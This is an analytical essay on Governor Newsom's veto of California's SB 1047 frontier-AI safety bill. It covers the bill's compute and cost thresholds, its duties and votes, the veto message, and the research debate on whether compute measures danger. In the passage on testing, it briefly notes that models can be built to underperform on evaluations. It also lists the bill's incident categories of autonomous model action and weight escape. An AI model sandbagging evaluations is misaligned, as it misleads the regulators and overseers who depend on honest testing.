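# Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing California's SB 1047

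## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it reach the governor?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power and ignored where people used them. Some observers take Newsom at his word, while others believe he was protecting the AI industry and needed a respectable explanation.

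### Which models the bill covered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like the models behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights at each step. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places.

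The final, enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had passed and sent to the governor, set two conditions for a "covered model". Its training compute had to exceed 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started, based on the developer's own reasonable estimate. The smallest data centre that counted as a "computing cluster" under the bill could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, it would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26.

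Companies often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on additional data. Under the bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever fine-tuned it took on a developer's duties. The bill also defined "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but did not exceed the compute threshold. Many of the original developer's duties extended to these derivatives. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was neither a covered model nor, by virtue of the fine-tuning, a derivative. A start-up that spent a few hundred thousand dollars adapting another company's model would not have been a developer under the bill.

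The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the two compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The original figures would have stayed in force until it did. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and changed only with inflation. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, the agency could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch, however low it set the compute threshold.

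### What a developer would have had to do

Most of the duties depend on one defined term, "critical harm". The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
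- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger piece of software that the model had not materially contributed to. It also excluded problems that use-based regulation addresses, such as biased hiring tools and bad medical advice to individual patients, unless they led to a catastrophe.

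Before training began, a developer would have had to put in place cybersecurity protections suited to the risk, including the risk of attack by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and every derivative the developer controlled. The press called this a "kill switch". The word "controlled" was important to companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights for anyone to download, because it meant they would not have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines. When deciding whether to shut a model down, a developer would have had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

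The third requirement before training, and the centre of the whole scheme, was a written safety and security protocol. In it the developer had to set out:

- its protections against critical harm;
- how it would test for that risk, including the risk from later modifications by others;
- the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown.

Under the bill, the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year, publish a copy redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

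Under the bill, developers would write their own protocols rather than have their models pass a particular test. They would be held to "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard of what a careful party would do in their position. In judging whether a developer had met it, a court could consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. Companies would have a lot of freedom but also a fair amount of uncertainty, because they would learn exactly what the standard required only when a court applied it. The duty of care also covered derivatives, including copies the developer did not control. Publishers of open weights therefore had more reason to worry about it than about the shutdown clause,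 which applied only to copies the developer controlled.

Before releasing the model, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied to internal use for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Within 30 days of first release or use, a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general. The company had to submit a new statement each year while the model remained in use.

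Two further duties ran for as long as the model was in service. From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. And it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill counted four things as incidents, provided they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm:

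- a model acting on its own and not at a user's request;
- the theft, leak or escape of model weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

### Enforcement, the Board and CalCompute

The state attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sued over any violation, seeking an injunction or damages. Developers who broke the safety rules would have faced civil penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, or 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Developers could not have used contracts to pass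 this liability on to their customers.

The bill would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Employees included contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks. The protection would also have covered warnings about models too small to count as covered models under the bill, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

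SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, ask what the computing power was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models.

A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's threshold updates, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen two each. Newsom and his successors would therefore have picked a majority of the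 body that approved the detailed rules, which is relevant to any complaint that the bill was too rigid.

The last part of the bill, which had little to do with safety, would have created a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power for research. The cluster would preferably have been at the University of California. The consortium's report would have been due by 1 January 2026, but this part of the bill would have taken effect only if a state budget funded it.

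### Amendments and votes

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and it met little resistance at first. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *CA SB1047* (2024), shows votes of 9–0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April and 11–0 in the next committee three weeks later. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May.

That record and the version list in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) show that the bill was amended at least ten times between March and August, the last two on 19 and 22 August. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed in the spring would have created a new state entity to oversee the development of these models. The most important changes came in August, when Wiener, on advice from industry, dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its work to the existing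 Government Operations Agency. He also removed the penalty of perjury, which had exposed people to criminal charges for false statements to the state. By the time the bill passed, "reasonable care" had replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance", which critics read as close to a guarantee. When the bill returned to the Senate, Wiener told his colleagues that the Assembly amendments had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*. He also mentioned changes to civil penalties and simpler rules on injunctions. Newsom's objections therefore concern a bill that Wiener had already cut back at the industry's urging.

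By then, the bill's supporters included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Opponents included OpenAI, prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi.

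The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Some members crossed party lines. Democrats such as Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low voted no, and the Republicans Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron voted yes. Many members did not vote on SB 1047; 64 did, compared with 77 on the Senate bill taken up just before it, a housing measure.

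The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day without debate. In CalMatters' transcript, the presiding officer announced 29 ayes and 9 noes, but other published tallies give 30 to 9, possibly because a vote was added after the announcement. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine.

### The governor's choice

The bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, according to LegiScan. The California Constitution gives the governor until 30 September to act on bills passed at the end of a two-year session. He can sign a bill, or he can veto it by returning it, with his written objections, to the house where it began. If he does neither by the deadline, the bill becomes law without his signature. Newsom could have taken this last option if he had doubts about SB 1047 but did not want to stop it. He could not approve only the parts he liked, because a California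 governor may strike individual items of spending from a bill but must accept or reject the rest as a whole.

Newsom vetoed the bill one day before his deadline. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists the bill as back in the Senate on 29 September, with consideration of the veto pending. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the full membership of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The Senate had passed SB 1047 with more than enough votes to meet that threshold, but the Assembly's 48 ayes were six short. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November 2024 deadline.

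## What did the veto message say?

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, a short letter to the members of the Senate. He opened with a neutral summary of the bill, then stated, without citing a source, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The consultancy Encina Advisors (2024) used the same figure in its economic analysis of the bill, taking it from Forbes magazine's list of the 50 most promising privately held AI companies. That list excludes publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, so the figure reflects California's strength in start-ups and private companies, not its share of the whole industry.

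### His objections

Newsom's main argument was about how to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that the key question was whether to regulate a model based on its cost and the number of computations needed to develop it, or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not answer the question directly, but the rest of the letter makes clear that he preferred to go by actual risk. He did not explain how the state would measure that risk. He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but he did not discuss the bill's yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

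He then argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether an AI system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, illustrated the point by noting that small models sometimes deal with electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may do low-risk work such as customer service.

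At the same time, Newsom thought the bill covered too much. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. This is only loosely true. The developer of a covered model would have needed a safety protocol and annual audits even if the public used the model only to draft emails. But as thezvi pointed out, the bill did not regulate functions. The developer's duties would have applied to the model as a whole, rather than separately to each thing it could do. According to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill*, no model had reached the $100 million threshold when Newsom vetoed the bill, though some experts expected one to do so within a year.

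Newsom wrote surprisingly little about innovation. He warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" at the end of a sentence about small models becoming dangerous, though he presumably meant that the bill would curtail it. He returned to the subject briefly at the end of the message, where he wrote that the state should protect people without "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

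His remaining objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean a study, based on measurements, of how quickly models are gaining abilities and what risks come with them. His examples of the right approach were the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, and his own agencies' work on threats to infrastructure. He did not say which parts of SB 1047 lacked support. On the day of the veto, he asked experts to produce the analysis, so the Legislature could not have used it when it wrote the bill.

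### What he conceded

In the second half of the letter, Newsom argued for regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, that the state should put proactive guardrails in place, and that consequences for "bad actors" must be clear and enforceable.

He also rejected opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role where national security was at stake. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This put him at odds with some supporters of the veto. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José, applauded his decision but said the issue "should be handled at the federal level", according to The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. OpenAI had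 also called for national regulation.

These concessions are less definite than they sound. Newsom did not say who must adopt safety protocols, and "bad actors" could mean careless developers or criminals who misuse a model. If he meant that developers should have protocols, he endorsed the central requirement of the bill he was vetoing. thezvi found it hard to reconcile this part of the letter with a belief that SB 1047 was bad.

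### Do the objections fit together?

The letter was difficult to summarise. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) first reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad" and then that he viewed it as overly sweeping. The Legislature would have had to lower or drop the thresholds to address his complaint about small models. That would have put duties on start-ups and university laboratories, which would have conflicted with a concern for innovation. The Legislature would have had to exempt more models to spare the basic functions of large systems, and the public would then have had even less reason to feel secure.

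Newsom's complaints that the bill was both too broad and too narrow are consistent if a model's size is as poor a guide to its danger as height is to eyesight. A law that required an eye test for every driver over six feet tall would waste the time of tall people with perfect sight and miss short people who cannot read a road sign.

The bill's narrowness does not easily justify a veto. As Michael Cohen, one of the critics thezvi quotes, pointed out, legislators can pass a law that covers only some of the dangerous cases and add the others later. The letter's only argument that narrowness is a reason to have no law at all is that the bill would create a "false sense of security", so people would stop worrying because they thought the state had dealt with the problem. Newsom gave no evidence that they would. The same argument would count against the narrower AI bills he had just signed, since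 each dealt with only a small part of the problem.

A preference for regulating AI by how it is used explains most of what Newsom wrote. Under this approach, a hospital that used a small model to choose treatments would have legal duties, while a company whose enormous model wrote birthday poems would not. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) similarly describes him as worried about compliance burdens that had no connection to "specific, articulated risks". Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed what's next* also concludes that he objected to regulating general capabilities instead of usage.

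This approach does not work well for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, objects to the use-based interpretation because a terrorist group that downloads and fine-tunes a model will not comply with California's regulations. Newsom's exemption for basic functions has a related problem, since a model might help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid through functions as basic as answering questions and writing code.

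Newsom's phrase about "actual risks" could also mean that the state should test models for dangerous abilities, whatever their size. Such a rule would cover a small model that is very good at designing pathogens, and it would fit his request for an analysis of capabilities. But a test before release cannot show whether a hospital will later give the model sensitive data. Someone would also have to decide which models to test, which would mean either returning to a size threshold or imposing a duty on every small developer. Newsom's objections make sense as a list of the bill's flaws, but I would not want to draft a replacement from them.

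Most of the commentators thezvi collected did not take the complaint about small models seriously. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed it was the real reason. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, was the only exception thezvi found, and he vouched for only some of Newsom's words. Newsom's ally Nancy Pelosi also seems to have missed the point. She thanked him for recognising the need to let "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI, although he had just criticised the bill for leaving small models out.

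### What he did not contest

Newsom did not object to the full shutdown requirement, the independent audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the penalties, the whistleblower protections or CalCompute. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only in his opening summary, without criticising it.

Some of these had been among the most disputed parts of the bill. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball wrote that liability was really the only major provision that had received much public debate. Some of the veto's defenders assumed that Newsom shared their view of it. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the bill's liability rules to penalising carmakers for accidents and says that Newsom "ultimately agreed". But the passage it quotes in support is about high-risk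 environments and basic functions, and does not mention liability.

Newsom's silence on the bill's individual duties does not mean that he approved of them. He thought the bill applied to the wrong models, so he had no need to discuss each duty, and he may have meant "stringent standards" as shorthand for all of them. But Wiener could not tell from the letter whether Newsom would have signed a bill with the same duties and different criteria for which models it covered.

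### What he said in public that month

Newsom had discussed the bill on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. He wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", according to remarks reproduced in Lazzaro's *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (2024). He said SB 1047 made that difficult because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who publish their models or code for others to use. He also said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), and he warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could hurt the state's competitiveness.

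Parts of the veto message resemble Newsom's earlier remarks at Dreamforce. There he said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". In the letter he asked for evidence and praised bills about "specific, known risks". He complained both times that the federal government had failed to regulate AI, though more gently in the letter.

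On stage, however, Newsom emphasized his worry that the bill would have too large an effect on an industry that California leads. In the letter, he gave that worry only a clause and dropped open source. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, one opponent's letter to readers, celebrated the veto for sparing open-source developers, whom Newsom had not mentioned in his reasons. thezvi accused him of reversing his earlier concern, first objecting that the bill threatened small developers and then calling it inadequate because it exempted them. A governor can hold both concerns, and he may choose different ones for a conference audience and a formal letter. Still, it is odd that the objection that the bill neglected small models, so prominent in the letter, does not appear in these press reports of what he said at Dreamforce less than two weeks earlier.

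He also gave an interview at the conference, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He described listening backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the bill had "created its own weather system" and was one of those rare bills where the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. He may have been joking. But the size threshold had been in the bill for months, and if he already considered it a basic mistake, the last phone call should not have mattered much.

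### The announcements of 29 September

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that SB 1047 "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution" to potential catastrophic risks. Read alone, this statement suggests he wanted a stronger bill.

Newsom's office announced that three experts would help California develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to produce the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing. Their work became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom also promised to keep working with the Legislature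 in its next session.

He also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying risks to energy infrastructure with the help of frontier model companies. Newsom told it to examine water systems in the coming year and communications soon after. Newsom's office also planned talks with labour groups and employers about AI at work. It said he had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, although its announcement lists 18.

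These initiatives support his claim that he took catastrophic risk seriously, but none of them required developers to guard against it. They are also in some tension with his main objection to SB 1047, that it concentrated on the largest models. Newsom asked his experts to analyse "frontier models", and his emergency planners were working with the companies that make them. Studying the largest models first is different from regulating only them, but it suggests that he, too, thought they were the place to start looking for catastrophic risks.

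### Wiener's reply

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by his office the same day, Senator Scott Wiener summarized the message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" and that the risks were urgent but the state must move with caution. He said the veto left companies that were building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

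Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", because some of the world's leading AI researchers had helped craft it. This is a weak answer, since Newsom had asked for a particular kind of analysis and Wiener cited the standing of the people involved. He could have said that no such analysis existed yet, or asked why a company needed to see one before writing its own safety plan.

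Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the Legislature, even though Wiener had met some of its fiercest critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and made significant changes in response to constructive criticism. This is Wiener's account, but other evidence fits it. Asked directly about the bill in May, Newsom equivocated and said that lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

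The same weekend, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in autonomous trucks. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said in that veto message that he had offered several amendments that were not accepted. He made no such claim about SB 1047. A governor has no duty to negotiate over a pending bill, but Newsom had more than seven months to say that SB 1047 covered too few models, if that was his main concern.

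By the next day Wiener was more conciliatory. He called the expert group and Newsom's acknowledgement of catastrophic risk "a big step forward" and would not say whether he planned to reintroduce the bill, according to Bloomberg's *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue ‘Not Going Away’* (2024). Later, while preparing to try again, he told KQED that he respected the governor's decision and that Newsom had made clear in his "detailed veto message" that he recognised the issue (*California lawmaker ready revive fight regulating AI*).

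## Are cost and computing power poor measures of danger?

Part of Newsom's case was the factual claim that a model's cost and training compute were a poor guide to its danger. He argued that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. Researchers were already debating this in 2024, and the models released since then allow a better test than was possible at the time.

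### What 10^26 operations amounts to

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter on each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

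A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model a fifth of that size would need about 83 trillion tokens.

Converting operations into dollars requires two more assumptions, the speed of each chip and its hourly price. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on a cluster of 20,000 chips. That speed is roughly 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $139 million.

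Other reasonable assumptions give quite different cost estimates. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, but most of the gap must come from assuming that each chip does more work. By their estimate, a model could have exceeded SB 1047's compute threshold and still cost too little to be covered.

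The bill's compute and cost conditions would also have diverged over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys for machine learning doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $139 million run would cost $100 million about a year later, and from then on the cost condition would determine which models the bill covered. After five years, $100 million would buy nearly 4×10^26 operations. Cost is a good measure of which developers can afford a compliance department, but it is a worse measure of danger than compute because cheaper chips do not make a model safer.

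### The case for counting operations

The evidence linking compute to danger starts with scaling laws. As developers use more compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a fairly regular curve. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that none of these links is exact and that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

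People who defend a compute threshold despite its flaws give mostly practical reasons. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data when it plans a training run, so it can estimate the compute before it starts. That matters for duties such as protecting weights from theft, which have to begin before the weights exist. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. The threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer could lower a model's test score while keeping its abilities, but if it cut compute without improving its methods, it would get a weaker model. The threshold also leaves start-ups and universities alone. Kelsey Piper, in the comment that thezvi quotes, likewise said that low barriers to entry for small firms were a good reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

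Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should serve as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They compare it to the European Union's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society. The rule does not imply that a platform with 44 million users is harmless.

SB 1047 would mostly have used computing power to decide which developers had to evaluate their models' risks. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to assess it, and only an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have stopped its release. Newsom's letter presented measuring computing power and evaluating "actual risks" as alternatives, although the bill combined them.

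Cost and computing power are imperfect measures of danger, and this gives Newsom his best argument about "basic functions". Heim and Koessler think developers should be able to drop precautions once testing shows them to be unnecessary. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations but lets a company whose model crosses it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 1047 as passed had no equivalent provision, though one extra clause could have fixed this. Without it, the developer of a huge but harmless model would have had to keep paying for annual audits for as long as it offered the model.

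Regulating by actual risk also has problems. Heim and Koessler describe risk estimates for general-purpose models as highly immature, because there is little history to go on and things could go wrong in an enormous number of ways. Tests of dangerous abilities are more developed, but they can miss an ability that is present, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Companies can choose tests that make their models look safe, or build a model to underperform on the tests. Nobody can run the tests before the model exists. Heim and Koessler also warn that testing can create a "false sense of exhaustiveness", which is close to the danger Newsom saw in the size threshold.

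An earlier draft of SB 1047 was closer to what Newsom wanted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that a May 2024 draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. As training became more efficient, this wording would have continued to cover models with that level of ability, including some smaller ones. It would also have made developers guess how well a model would perform before they had trained it. The final bill dropped this wording, so Newsom's objection to the threshold was stronger against the bill he received than against the May draft.

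### Getting more from less

Two months before the Legislature passed the bill, Hooker (2024) published the fullest academic critique of the threshold, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that governments had chosen figures such as 10^26 without scientific justification, and that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for a fixed number. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that made similar recommendations in a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question, though that does not make the technical points wrong.

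Hooker's most striking evidence is how much small models have improved. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are less damaging to SB 1047 than they look, because the number of parameters is only one part of training compute. By the formula above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about twice as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion. Some of the small models that beat bigger ones may have done so because they had more training. When Hooker wrote, no model in public use had reached 10^26 operations, so there was no evidence on whether models below that threshold could match those above it.

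The techniques behind the improvement are a more serious problem. Pistillo and Villalobos, who would rather repair compute thresholds than abandon them, examined four ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a finished model further | Performance rises by about 2% once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
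| Model reuse | Using an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it | 20–76% less training compute |
| More computing in use | Letting a finished model do more work on each question | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing in use |

The best-known form of model reuse is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher crossed SB 1047's threshold, its developer would already have had to assess it. But because the student is a new model rather than a copy, it would probably have fallen outside the bill's rules on derivatives. Someone with ordinary access to a covered model could have built a cheaper imitation without taking on any of the bill's duties.

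The last row of the table shows the largest loophole. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer willing to use 100,000 to a million times more computing on each question could cut the computing used in training by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. No company could serve millions of customers that way, but a government or a criminal group with one problem to solve might be willing to pay for the extra computing.

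This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls it a big challenge for compute thresholds but expects gains to level off, so that someone who gave 100,000 times the usual computing power to a model like GPT-4 might waste most of it. Lawmakers also could not easily count this computing, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer could not know in advance. To this extent, Newsom was right that a model's danger depends partly on how people deploy it.

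Heim and Koessler partly answer this objection. They accept that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. But they argue that developers can apply the same improvements to large models, and that some work better on them, so the largest models should remain the most capable. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, as a safety margin.

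Hooker also complained that laws did not specify exactly what computation to count. Some models use only a few of their many specialised parts on any given question, and products often pass a task through several models in turn. SB 1047 had a similar gap because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. If a company trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuned it a year later with another 3×10^25, the text did not make clear whether to add the two. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the federal government count fine-tuning whenever it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, a rule that would also have worked in California.

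### How quickly the threshold would have aged

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The requirement would fall tenfold in about 2.1 years if it fell threefold each year, or in about 1.3 years if it fell sixfold each year. Heim and Koessler note that only a few papers have tried to measure the real rate, so both rates used here are illustrative.

SB 1047 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027, two and a quarter years after the veto, to make its first update. By then, a developer could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations using 2024 methods with about a twelfth of the compute at the slower rate, or less than a fiftieth at the faster rate. Since chips are also getting cheaper, a model as capable as the $139 million one would cost about $33 million after one year and $8 million after two, even at the slower rate.

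Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would not have helped, because a training run of that size would have cost about $14 million even at 2024 prices, far below the bill's fixed cost condition. That condition would soon have decided by itself which models the bill covered, and officials could not adjust it as they could the compute threshold. This supports Newsom's view that the bill could not keep pace with the technology better than anything in his letter does.

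The case for lowering the threshold is less clear. Heim and Koessler write that lowering it keeps it tied to the same level of ability, but also brings in more small firms and university laboratories as training gets cheaper. There may also be reason to raise it, if regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless or society builds better defences against them. If the aim is to watch models whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise as the largest models grow. Hooker proposed a moving threshold that would cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures.

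SB 1047 focused on the largest models because their abilities were hardest to predict, but it defined critical harm in absolute terms. A model that can help someone kill thousands of people does not become less dangerous because a more powerful one appears.

### What later models showed

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best single piece of evidence for Newsom's argument. OpenAI had trained each earlier generation with roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

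From about September 2024, developers learned to use the training that follows the main run to improve a model's reasoning so much that they could cut the main run's compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on later training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. Its spending would drop from well above SB 1047's cost threshold to well below it.

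GPT-5 was not the only case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic and considered this a disaster.

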